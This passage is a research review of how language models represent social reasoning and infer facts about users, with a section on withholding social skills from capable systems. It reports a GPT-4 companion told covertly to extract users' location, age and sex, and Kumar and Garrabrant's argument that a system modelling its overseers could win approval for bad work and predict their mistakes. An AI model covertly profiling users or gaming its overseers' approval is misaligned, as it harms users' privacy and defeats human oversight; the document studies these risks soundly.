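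The researchers also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, and grouping by the best measure of the prompts' meaning scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after the researchers adjusted for similar meanings, but this adjustment shrank the difference considerably more than adjusting for similar words did.

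These checks compare the prompts but not the answers. The method examines neurons at the last token before the answer, when the model is about to choose a word. Three of the nine social tasks have answers like "joyful", "sad" or "ashamed", so some of the neurons these tasks share may help the model choose a word for a feeling but not help it work out what the feeling is.

The social tasks are also simple. In the one about beliefs, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle inside, and the task is to identify whether he believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Because his belief matches the facts, the model doesn't have to distinguish the two, unlike in the Sally and Anne story. The researchers note that many of their tasks have no matching brain data, so assigning each one to a human brain network is partly a guess.

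### Disabling parameters that matter for false beliefs

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, used harder stories and got a less tidy result. (This is a different team from the one behind Social-R1.) They looked for important parameters instead of important neurons. A parameter's sensitivity is roughly how much worse the model's answers would get if someone changed it slightly. They estimated it from *n* theory-of-mind examples:

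sensitivity of parameter *j* = (1/*n*) × Σ (∂ℓᵢ/∂θⱼ)²

where ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts the last word of example *i*, and θⱼ is the parameter. They picked the most sensitive parameters, then took out any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text. What remained should matter for theory of mind but not for language in general. They masked these parameters, meaning they replaced each one with the average of the unmasked parameters in the same matrix. The models needed only a tiny mask, of between 2 and 50 parameters per million.

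The test was a set of Kosinski's false-belief stories and their true-belief variants. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

| Model | Theory of mind, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.9 | 47.9 | 7.22 | 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
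| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3 | 38.1 | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Fourteen of the fifteen models use rotary position encoding to keep track of word order, and thirteen of those lost between 6 and 23 points on theory of mind. Masking the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. The losses are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 mask sizes on each model and reported the one that did the most damage.

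The mask did not remove theory of mind selectively, because most of the models also did worse on MMLU, the exam of academic knowledge, and much worse when asked to repeat a passage word for word, especially a long one. Perplexity rose only slightly despite these losses, perhaps because a model can usually predict the next word of ordinary text from the few words before it.

The scores on individual story types also suggest that masking didn't remove the model's idea of a false belief. Masking raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers from 87.5 to 96.0, but lowered its score from 41.0 to 17.0 on the variant where the container is open, so the label shouldn't mislead anyone. The model seems to have relied more on the label and less on the rest of the story.

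### How the mask disrupts attention

The explanation that Wu and colleagues propose has little to do with minds. In the attention step, the model has to decide how much each earlier token matters to the current one. In a model with rotary position encoding, this works as follows:

1. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and another called a key for each token it can draw on.
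2. It splits each list into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow. For the token at position *p*, arrow *m* turns by an angle of *p* × *b*^(−2*m*/*d*), where *d* is the length of the list and *b* is a large constant.
3. It multiplies the query by each key. The product is large when their arrows are long and point in similar directions.
4. It converts the products into shares of attention that add up to 1.

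The rotation encodes how far apart two tokens are. If an arrow turns 10 degrees per token, the arrows for the 3rd and 7th tokens end up 40 degrees further apart than they started, and so do those for the 103rd and 107th. Arrows with a high *m* turn more slowly, and in these models some of the slow arrows have unusually large values. The masked parameters clustered in the parts of the query and key matrices that produce these arrows, so masking them damaged the signals that attention depends on most.

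One result was that attention went to the wrong tokens. In many models, much of the attention goes to a marker that opens the text. This marker carries little information, but shares of attention have to add up to 1, and it gives the spare attention somewhere harmless to go. Researchers call it an attention sink. Where the sink shifted, masking widened the average angle between the query and the marker's key from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees and slightly shortened both. The product of a query and a key is the length of each multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them, so using the averages it changed from

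12.95 × 4.22 × cos 66.5° ≈ 21.8

to

12.76 × 3.91 × cos 69.2° ≈ 17.7

This is a drop of nearly a fifth, and some attention shifted from the marker to other tokens. In one example, an attention head that had focused on words like "the" and "of" started focusing on commas.

A model can easily fail a false-belief test this way. Suppose James puts his keys in a drawer and goes for a run, and Linda moves them to a cabinet. To predict where James will look, the model has to connect the keys with the drawer, the move with the cabinet, and his absence with the time of the move. A model that mixes these up will get James's belief wrong, but it will also struggle to copy out the story.

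Wu and colleagues interpret the drops in MMLU scores as closer to a loss of social skill. Business ethics had one of the largest drops, while scores on school mathematics and questions about global facts fell little or improved. But scores on logical fallacies also fell, and spotting a fallacy doesn't require a theory of mind. The pattern could equally reflect how much a question depends on reading a passage closely.

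Jamba, the one model without rotary position encoding, did slightly better on theory of mind after masking. That fits the proposed mechanism, but Jamba's architecture differs from the others' in several ways, and it was already poor at repeating long passages. One unusual model isn't enough to show that theory of mind works differently in all models without rotary encoding.

### Building in a social module

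Developers can also try to create a separate social part. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started with small pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters. They gave every layer four modules, called the Language, Logic, Social and World experts, and added a router that sends each token to one of them. They called the result MiCRo.

MiCRo's training had three stages. The first trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples, in which GPT-4o had labelled each phrase with the expert that should handle it. About a third of the examples were social, covering irony, white lies, emotions and false beliefs. The second stage trained only the router on the same examples. The third trained the whole model on a large general dataset, without labels for which expert to use. The experts remained specialised after this stage.

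Removing the Social expert made MiCRo slightly better at mathematics, whereas removing the Logic expert made it much worse. A larger version with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, according to the project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026). In the conference version of the paper, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) report that removing an expert substantially lowers scores on tests that need its specialism. At least in small models, developers can build a social part that can be removed without harming mathematics.

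The evidence that this part holds MiCRo's social skill is weaker. GPT-4o sorted the subjects in MMLU and another broad exam, BBH, into the four domains. The "social" group in BBH had four tasks: spotting sarcasm, recommending films, judging whether statements about sport are plausible, and solving logic puzzles about who is lying. Only spotting sarcasm clearly requires understanding other people. Scores on this group also fell significantly when the researchers removed the World expert, so the Social expert doesn't handle these tasks alone.

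The researchers also ran a localiser, a technique from brain imaging that finds the units whose responses differ most between two kinds of text. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the localisers for language and for demanding reasoning mostly picked out the matching experts, but the one for theory of mind didn't pick out the Social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest this was because the theory-of-mind localiser used only 10 pairs of texts, compared with 240 for language. *The LLM Language Network* (2025), an earlier study that Badr AlKhamissi worked on, applied localisers to ordinary language models. According to Han and colleagues, it found neurons specific to language and showed that language tasks depended on them, but its results for reasoning were mixed.

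### How the findings fit together

The two searches in ordinary models produced different results partly because they covered different parts of the model. Han and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons. Wu and colleagues altered parameters in both the feed-forward and attention steps, but traced the damage to attention. A model could have specialised neurons for judging how Ali feels and still rely on general-purpose attention to find out what happened to him. Damaging that attention would impair both social reasoning and other abilities, but it wouldn't show that the same neurons handle both.

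The methods also treat shared parts differently. The two prompts about Ali have the same length and word order, so the parts that track position do much the same on both and, like neuron C, get an attribution near zero. The sensitivity measure doesn't compare two prompts, so it picks up any parameter that strongly affects the answer, including those that track position. Wu and colleagues tried to screen out general-purpose parameters by excluding those that mattered most for web text, but web text rarely requires as much careful tracking as a story about moving keys.

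This also explains why the two results on language seem to conflict. In the first study, disabling the neurons for a language task lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point, but removing MiCRo's Language expert reduced most scores to about chance. The first study's language tasks mostly tested details of grammar, such as whether "keys" takes "is" or "are", and a model can lose those details and still follow a story. MiCRo's Language expert handles most tokens in the early layers, so without it the other experts get little usable input. Whether social skill in these models requires language therefore depends on whether "language" means correct grammar or any ability to read the prompt.

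The tasks also differ in how much context a model must track. "Ali just won the competition" requires very little, while the belief stories require much more. A model could therefore use mostly specialised neurons for the short questions and a larger share of general-purpose components for the long ones. Real conversations are probably more like the stories, because a user may mention a bereavement and ask an unrelated question ten messages later.

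Model size is the other possible explanation. The models that showed general damage had 1 to 8 billion parameters, while those with clear specialisation had at least 24 billion. Larger models might have more room for specialised parts. But the six larger models show no obvious trend with size. The ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap was 3.5 in the smallest and 4.3 in the largest, and it peaked at 5.9 in a 32-billion-parameter model. The obvious way to separate these explanations would be to run both methods on the same models and stories. Adding a photograph version of each story, like Zaitchik's, would also help.

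### Finding a skill and changing it

Suppose the more optimistic study is right, and social reasoning in large models has largely its own neurons. A developer still might not be able to delete the skill by removing them. Replacing an activation with its value from the alternative prompt feeds the model the wrong information, which is different from taking information away. Han and colleagues compared three ways of disabling the neurons for one social task in Qwen2.5-32B:

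| Replacement value | Loss on other social tasks | Loss on non-social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the alternative prompt | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| The neuron's average activation | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Setting the neurons to zero, which is closest to deleting them, lowered scores on other social tasks by only 1.5 points. The damage was still selective, but the model kept nearly all of its social skill. Other neurons may carry the same information, or each social task may depend mostly on neurons that the others don't use.

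The developer could disable more neurons, but then the damage spreads. The researchers tried this in the same model, averaging over all four domains and using values from the alternative prompts:

| Share of neurons disabled | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Increasing the share of neurons removed from 0.1% to 5% more than doubled the loss in the target domain but multiplied the loss elsewhere by eight. The neurons at the top of each list are fairly specialised, and those further down are increasingly shared with other domains. With this method, a developer can remove a small part of a skill with little effect on other skills, but removing much more of it harms them too.

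Knowing which neurons a model uses for social reasoning also doesn't reliably predict how training will affect its other skills. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons protect existing skills, because learning something new in one domain then disturbs the others less. If so, social training should not harm mathematical ability, and in RLVER it mostly didn't. But when Zhao and colleagues retrained all of a model's parameters on emotional material, its score on academic knowledge collapsed. Ordinary training adjusts whichever parameters raise the reward or improve the predictions, not only those in the neurons that were most important beforehand.

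Training on something else might also improve social skill without changing the social neurons. For example, a model that got better at following long documents would make fewer mistakes about what James saw before his run, because its social neurons would receive better information. Holding those neurons fixed would not stop this improvement.

Developers also don't need to know where a skill sits in a model to train it. RLVER, for example, trained a model without looking for social neurons. Researchers could test whether location matters by training only the top social neurons on social questions, with the rest of the model frozen, then repeating the training with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. If training the social neurons gave much larger gains on unfamiliar social tests and no larger losses in mathematics, knowing where they are would be useful for training as well as for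 explaining what the model does.

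## Can a developer choose whether a model builds a picture of its user?

Of the three skills, user modelling looks like the easiest to control, because the developer decides what information the model receives. A chatbot with no record of last month's conversations can't bring up a divorce the user mentioned in one of them. But a model can infer a surprising amount about a user from a single message, and deleting old records doesn't prevent that.

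### Ability, information and use

Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to take her sister for dinner on Friday, and adds that it can't be before seven because she always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn on the way home. A hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre particular to Melbourne, so a well-read model can infer where she lives. In an earlier conversation, she mentioned that her sister can't eat gluten. The reply depends on whether the model can make the inference, whether it has the earlier conversation, and whether it uses what it has:

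| Can infer the city | Has the earlier conversation | Uses both | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | Asks which city she is in |
| Yes | No | Yes | Suggests restaurants in Melbourne |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggests Melbourne restaurants with gluten-free menus |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks which city she is in |

The first and last replies are identical, so she can't tell a chatbot that lacks the ability from one that is holding back.

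Developers can also give the model a written profile of the user, so it has less to infer. *UserToolBench* (2026) tests the harder case by hiding the profile. The model has to use a record of the user's behaviour to distinguish lasting preferences from incidental details and notice when a newer choice overrides an older one.

### Guessing facts about people from what they write

The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues. They collected comments that 520 Reddit users had posted between 2012 and early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling the users' age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status wherever the comments revealed them. They then asked nine language models to guess the same facts.

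GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. The match rate was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%), and it was 86.2% for location. Unlike GPT-4, the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases.

These figures measure agreement with the labellers, who may sometimes have been wrong. They also cover only the facts that a person could work out with reasonable confidence. The test used 1,066 of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 users), or about a quarter. GPT-4 can therefore recover most of what a patient stranger could, at about a hundredth of the cost, but the 85.5% figure doesn't apply to everything about a random Reddit user.

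The ability to profile an author seems to come with ordinary language training. Staab and colleagues tested existing models without training them to profile anyone. GPT-4 also beat every earlier system on a standard author-profiling competition from 2018, even though researchers had built those systems for the task. Within the Llama 2 family, accuracy rose with model size, from 51% at 7 billion parameters to 66% at 70 billion, much as EQ-Bench scores did.

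General knowledge probably explains much of this. A model that has learned about Australian roads can locate the woman who mentioned a hook turn, even if nobody wanted it to profile people. GPT-4 matched 84.2% of labels in a category where the labellers had often needed a web search but little reasoning, and 77.9% in the category below, which took more reasoning. A developer who wanted to remove the ability would also have to remove many ordinary facts.

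Later models can do this with less obvious material than a person's own writing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) had models reconstruct people's profiles from the adverts they had been shown online. The models matched or beat human guessers, and in one comparison Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was about a quarter smaller than the humans'.

A chatbot can also actively seek clues about its user. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a friendly companion with a hidden instruction to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. A second copy of GPT-4 played the user and was told not to reveal any of these. Over 224 conversations, the companion guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. Its 67.9% accuracy for sex is only modestly above the 50% or so expected by chance, but its 60.3% accuracy for location would be hard to reach by luck.

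### Does the model hold a description of the user?

Making a good guess when asked is different from keeping track of the user unprompted. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a running description inside Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations:

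P(user is an older adult) = σ(θ · *x*)

Here *x* is a list of 5,120 activations at the last token, θ is a list of weights the probe learns, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The best probe for each attribute was right between 94% and 98% of the time on conversations it hadn't trained on.

This seemed to show that the model represents its user, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier with no access to the model does about as well. It only counts short runs of words and letters in the conversation:

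| Attribute | Probe on the model | Word and letter counts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Social class | 97% | 96% |

The invented users revealed who they were so plainly that the model had almost nothing left to infer. Garg points out that these scores therefore can't establish whether the model has a picture of the user.

Chen and colleagues' probes grew more accurate in later layers, and they took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But the probes read only the last token, and early layers have had less chance to bring in information from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy could have improved because more information about the earlier words had reached that token.

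The test with real people is weaker than it appears. Nineteen volunteers chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed its apparent estimates of their traits. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all nineteen volunteers had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Guessing "adult, female, college-educated" for everyone would have been right about 86% of the time, provided neither of the two oldest participants was over 64.

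The evidence from changing the activations is better. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message and used their weights as directions in which to push the model:

new *x* = *x* + 8*v*

where *v* is the direction for, say, high social class. They did this in ten of the model's layers while it answered 30 questions per attribute, and GPT-4 judged which of two answers was meant for which kind of user. It was right at least 93% of the time for every attribute, when guessing would give 50%. In one case the model had listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After a push towards low social class, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

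Garg's objection doesn't affect this result, because counting words can't change what a model writes. But a strong enough push towards "older adult" might make any answer sound as if it were for an older adult, even if the model normally makes little use of that direction. There is some evidence from the volunteers that the model uses such directions without being pushed. The dashboard wrongly showed one man as female, and the model was suggesting dresses to him. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the dashboard misidentified the person but matched how the model was treating them.

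Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied what models do without a push. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one of which contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. For each pair, they measured how much the hints changed the activations *A*:

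change = ‖*A*(with hints) − *A*(without hints)‖ / ‖*A*(film request alone)‖

The double bars mean the length of the list of numbers, treated as an arrow. In five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this change tended to be larger when the recommended films differed more. For hints that the user was Black, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. Hints that the user was white didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlation for those hints never exceeded 0.34.

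This links the internal change to ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model has inferred. The model might recommend children's films to someone who talks about playground games because it takes them for a child, or because the conversation has mentioned children. A useful control would attribute the same hints to somebody else, such as a neighbour who celebrates Kwanzaa. If the recommendations changed just as much, the model would be responding to the topic and not to a picture of the user.

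*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signs of belonging to the same group changed models' behaviour in different ways, and that dialect stood out most. A model may therefore respond to many separate associations rather than have a single entry for "race" that a developer could find and edit.

### Using six months of conversation

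If user modelling came automatically with general capability, the strongest current models should be very good at it when they have plenty of information. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave models conversation histories with simulated users, each covering about six months and averaging 163,000 tokens. Models then had to choose which of five replies best suited the user's current preferences. Some preferences had changed after an event in the user's life, and the user had mentioned the event but not the new preference.

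In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes to be comforted with stories. After a fire at her restaurant and a heritage award, she starts to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The right reply is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong replies is a vivid story of the kind she used to like.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, four of them among the 25, had answered wrongly without the full history, so a model that ignored the history and picked the most sensible-looking reply would probably be wrong most of the time. A low score may therefore mean that a model relies too much on its default judgment of what makes a good reply.

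Newer models were not consistently better:

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | GPT-5 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2 |

The same is true of two much more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Li and colleagues tested on 200 questions about changed preferences. They varied what the models could read:

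| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |

Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help, so buried clues weren't the cause of the failures. Stating the change did help, which suggests that the models often hadn't inferred it. But Astra still got half the questions wrong even when the user had spelled out what she wanted. When it read replies one at a time, it identified the preference expressed in about 82% of them. Much of the remaining gap therefore looks like a failure to act on the information, and a developer could probably reduce it by training.

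Some of the inferences are also debatable. For example, it isn't obvious that a heritage award should make someone prefer bullet points to stories. But most of the changes make sense to human readers. Three people read the key conversation for each of 60 questions, and a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of the questions.

Other tests rank models differently. GPT-5 did badly on HorizonBench, but it was among the stronger models on *LikeBench* (2025), which scores how likeable a model is over repeated conversations with a simulated user. Versions of GPT-5 scored 40–55% on *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which tests whether models can infer preferences that users only hint at. Models did worse on that test when a user's tastes did not fit the stereotype for people like them. They seem to fill in missing information about a user with what is typical of similar people.

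Models get better at inferring someone's city or age from text as they get larger, at least within Llama 2. How well a model serves the same person over months is much less closely tied to its general capability, as was the case with comforting people.

### What each control changes

Most of the controls available to developers limit what a model sees or what it does with it:

| Control | What it limits | What remains possible |
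|---|---|---|
| Turning memory off, or deleting old conversations | Information | Inference from the current conversation |
| Withholding the user's account profile | Information | Inference of the same facts from wording |
| Stripping names, places and ages from text | Information | Inference from context and slang |
| Telling the model not to infer or use sensitive traits | Use | The inference itself, if the instruction fails or changes |
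| Training the model to refuse profiling requests | Use | Profiling through requests that it doesn't recognise |
| Cancelling an internal direction | Use, and perhaps ability | Inference from cues that rely on other directions |

Memory is the most familiar of these. ChatGPT and other chatbots can carry information from one conversation to the next, and users can switch this off. What the developer stores also matters. When Li and colleagues had Astra and Argon write notes about the user and answer from those instead of the conversations, Astra's score fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. Keeping only notes therefore makes a model's picture of the user less accurate, but not necessarily more private, because the notes can still mention a diagnosis or a divorce.

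How long a company keeps conversations matters because later models may be able to infer more from them than today's models can. In Staab and colleagues' test, GPT-4 profiled people from Reddit comments that were at least seven years old, which the writers could hardly have foreseen. Deletion is the only control in the table that guards against this risk.

Removing obvious identifiers works less well. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out places, names, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 points in the easiest cases but by less than 8 in the hardest, because the clue there was something like a mention of a hook turn, which no list of identifiers would include.

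Limits on how a model uses what it infers about users work only if the model follows them. In 2023, Llama 2 models refused none of the profiling requests and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%, often apparently because a comment touched on a subject like domestic violence. Developers may have made their models stricter since then. Telling a model to ignore demographics is also unreliable. Yan and colleagues found that this sometimes made recommendations more stereotyped. Training can also undermine these limits, since rewarding a model for users' approval may teach it to exploit what it infers about them.

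Cancelling an internal direction comes closest to removing something from the model. If *a* is the model's activation and *v* is the direction that a set of hints adds, scaled to length 1, the developer replaces *a* with

*a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

For example, if *a* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes everything along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. Yan and colleagues tried this on the three smaller models, where it often reduced the hints' influence on film recommendations more than the instruction did, and general test scores mostly held steady. But cancelling one trait's influence while keeping another's worked only for some models and some traits.

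Better recommendations also don't show that the model has lost the ability to infer things about its user. It might still name the user's likely age if asked. To remove that ability, a developer would probably have to change what the model learns, for instance by filtering its training data. But a filter that removed the clues to people's traits would probably also remove much of what the model learns about the world.

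The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built instead lets users see and correct the model's apparent picture of them, so the man who was getting suggestions of dresses could set his gender to male and ask again. Some women in the study also set their gender to male and got longer, more detailed answers, which one of them said made her sad.

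## Can social-cognitive skills be withheld from a capable model?

Most controls on user modelling limit what a model sees or does but leave it able to understand people. A more drastic idea is to build a capable system that never learns much about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged safety researchers to put more effort into this. A related 2020 proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internals to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else.

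### Why leave people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean a system's model of how people think or judge, such as a program that accurately predicts which outcomes people will approve of. What people approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection, which creates a problem for anyone checking the system's work.

Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and the city's officials like the design. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the officials, the officials probably like the design because it is good. If the system also knows what impresses them, it may have found a bad design that looks good.

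Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half of the designs are good, and officials approve 90% of the good ones. They also approve 10% of the bad designs from a system that knows only transport, but 80% of the bad designs from a system that knows what officials like. The chance that an approved design is good is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

for the first system, and

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%

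for the second. The officials are no more careless in the second case, but their approval now tells them almost nothing. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. The argument assumes that something pushes the system towards approval, as training on people's ratings does.

They also expect a faulty system to do more harm if it understands people. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a system's goal, a puzzle-solving system would avoid solving puzzles, but a system built to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them. A system that understands psychology well could also predict its overseers' mistakes. Two other worries are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and modelling beings with goals might produce parts of the system with goals of their own.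 Kumar and Garrabrant think the second adds only a little risk.

### What such a system would lack

One objection to withholding these skills is that a system that knows little about people will understand their wishes poorly. If asked for the bus timetable that minimises the average journey time, it might cut the stop outside the hospital because few passengers use it. A person would know without being told that this is unacceptable. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this objection. Explicit goals usually leave out something people care about, which is why many researchers want systems that can work out what people mean. If a system can't do this, someone has to specify each useful task in a way that requires no knowledge of people.

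They also concede that almost any task contains information about people. A transport network is for moving people around, and even a puzzle reveals something about its designer. And modelling people may be the best way to do many jobs.

A STEM AI, confined to scientific problems, would have a narrower range of uses. It would still be extremely valuable if it could design new medicines or materials. But it couldn't help with research on making AI do what people want, so it might speed up the development of powerful technologies without making them any safer. It could also build a second system that isn't confined to scientific problems.

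In a debate with Garrabrant, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection (Bensinger, 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). Shah agreed that a system that had learned little about people would be less likely to trick them. But he wanted people to oversee how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and their feedback would teach it about them. An engineer who tells the system only whether its bridge can carry the load teaches it about bridges, but if she also tells it which parts of its reasoning seem sound, it learns about her too. Keeping the system ignorant of people would therefore mean giving up the safeguard of overseeing its reasoning.

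Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about that safeguard. He thought 20 years of work might let researchers tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or modelling them for legitimate reasons. Whether to avoid human models therefore depends largely on how good oversight can get. Garrabrant and Shah disagreed less about which tasks AI should do. Shah favoured steering it towards tasks like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, because he thought the task mostly determines how much a system needs to model people.

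Kumar and Garrabrant had also suggested training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, where it would be much less likely to develop models of humans than if it learned from human text and video. Developers of language models trained them on human text instead. Anyone who now wants a capable model without social skills has to remove the text that teaches those skills from the training data, remove the skills from the trained model, or stop people from using them.

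### Filtering the training data

The best-studied comparison comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used a stand-in for the truly dangerous material: questions about topics such as virology that experts consider harmless in themselves. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each, and filtered the text for some of them in up to two stages:

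1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training data.
2. In some versions, a small language model read the remaining documents and decided which to keep. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this stage and discarded them all.

The second stage needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on general tests, including academic questions on other subjects and common-sense reasoning about physical objects. They caution that filtering discarded a lot of text and may have had effects that standard tests miss.

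Filtering was also unusually hard to reverse. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further, and a few hundred training steps can usually undo earlier safeguards. The filtered models still did poorly on the biology questions after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Such a filter can drop a paragraph on diabetes from a cookery page and keep the recipe. They used it to remove medical ability, and it damaged other abilities less than document filtering did. It was also more effective on larger models, and it slowed their largest models' progress in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

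O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, not for every ability that a developer can describe. It does not seem to work for tendencies, such as rudeness, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. When two other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to misuse than models trained on unfiltered data.

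### Why social content is harder to filter

Theory of mind is a skill rather than a tendency, and models learn it from a large share of their training documents. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, points out that books and other training material are full of people acting on what they believe and want. Novels, diaries and advice columns are obvious examples, but a chemistry textbook that says "you might expect the solution to turn blue" also describes a false belief, as does a programmer's note that users think a button saves their work.

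Theory of mind would be harder to filter by keyword than biology because the blocklist would have to include common words such as "thinks", "wants" and "knows", while blocking "pathogen" leaves most documents untouched. *Position* (2026), which warns that governments could use such techniques for censorship, notes that keyword filters remove specific facts more easily than abstract concepts or viewpoints. Filters based on language models can target more abstract content and are becoming easier to build, but they still need a boundary between what to keep and what to discard.

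Even an accurate filter would work poorly on social content because it is so common. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains hazardous biology, and a filter removes 95% of those documents and nothing else. Out of a million documents, 50 hazardous ones remain, or about 0.005%. Now suppose 900 documents in 1,000 contain some social content, and an equally good filter removes 95% of them. Out of every 1,000 documents, 45 social ones and 100 others remain. Social documents still make up 31% of what is left, and the developer has lost about 85% of the original documents. The figure of 900 is a guess, but any figure near it leads to the same problem.

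Filtering tokens would keep more of the text, because a developer could cut the remark about what you might expect and keep the chemistry. But the cuts would also affect general skills. In one of the general tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, and in another it chooses how an everyday scene continues. The biology filter could leave scores on these tests unchanged because they barely involve viruses. A filter for social content would probably lower them, and it would be hard to tell whether the model had lost social skill or general competence with language.

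Social skills removed by filtering might also be easier to restore than hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to restoring hazardous knowledge may be getting good training data, because experts have to collect or write it. The biology documents and test questions in their study came from a larger project, whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Equivalent training data for social skills would be cheap, because 300 million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 novels, and many more novels than that are free to download.

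The filtered biology models also did well on questions about facts they had never learned when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Users constantly supply information about themselves, so a model with good general reasoning might infer some of what they believe and want, even if it had read little about people in training. How much it could infer is unknown.

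Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a generally capable language model on text with little social content. Programs that predict protein shapes work without theory of mind, but they also can't write an essay or fix a computer program, so they don't show what a general model would lose. Researchers could feasibly run a small version of the experiment by using Rathi and Radford's method to filter passages about beliefs and feelings out of the training text, then testing the model on false-belief stories and on matching stories about outdated photographs. If the model failed only the false-belief stories, that would be good evidence that the filtering had selectively removed theory of mind.

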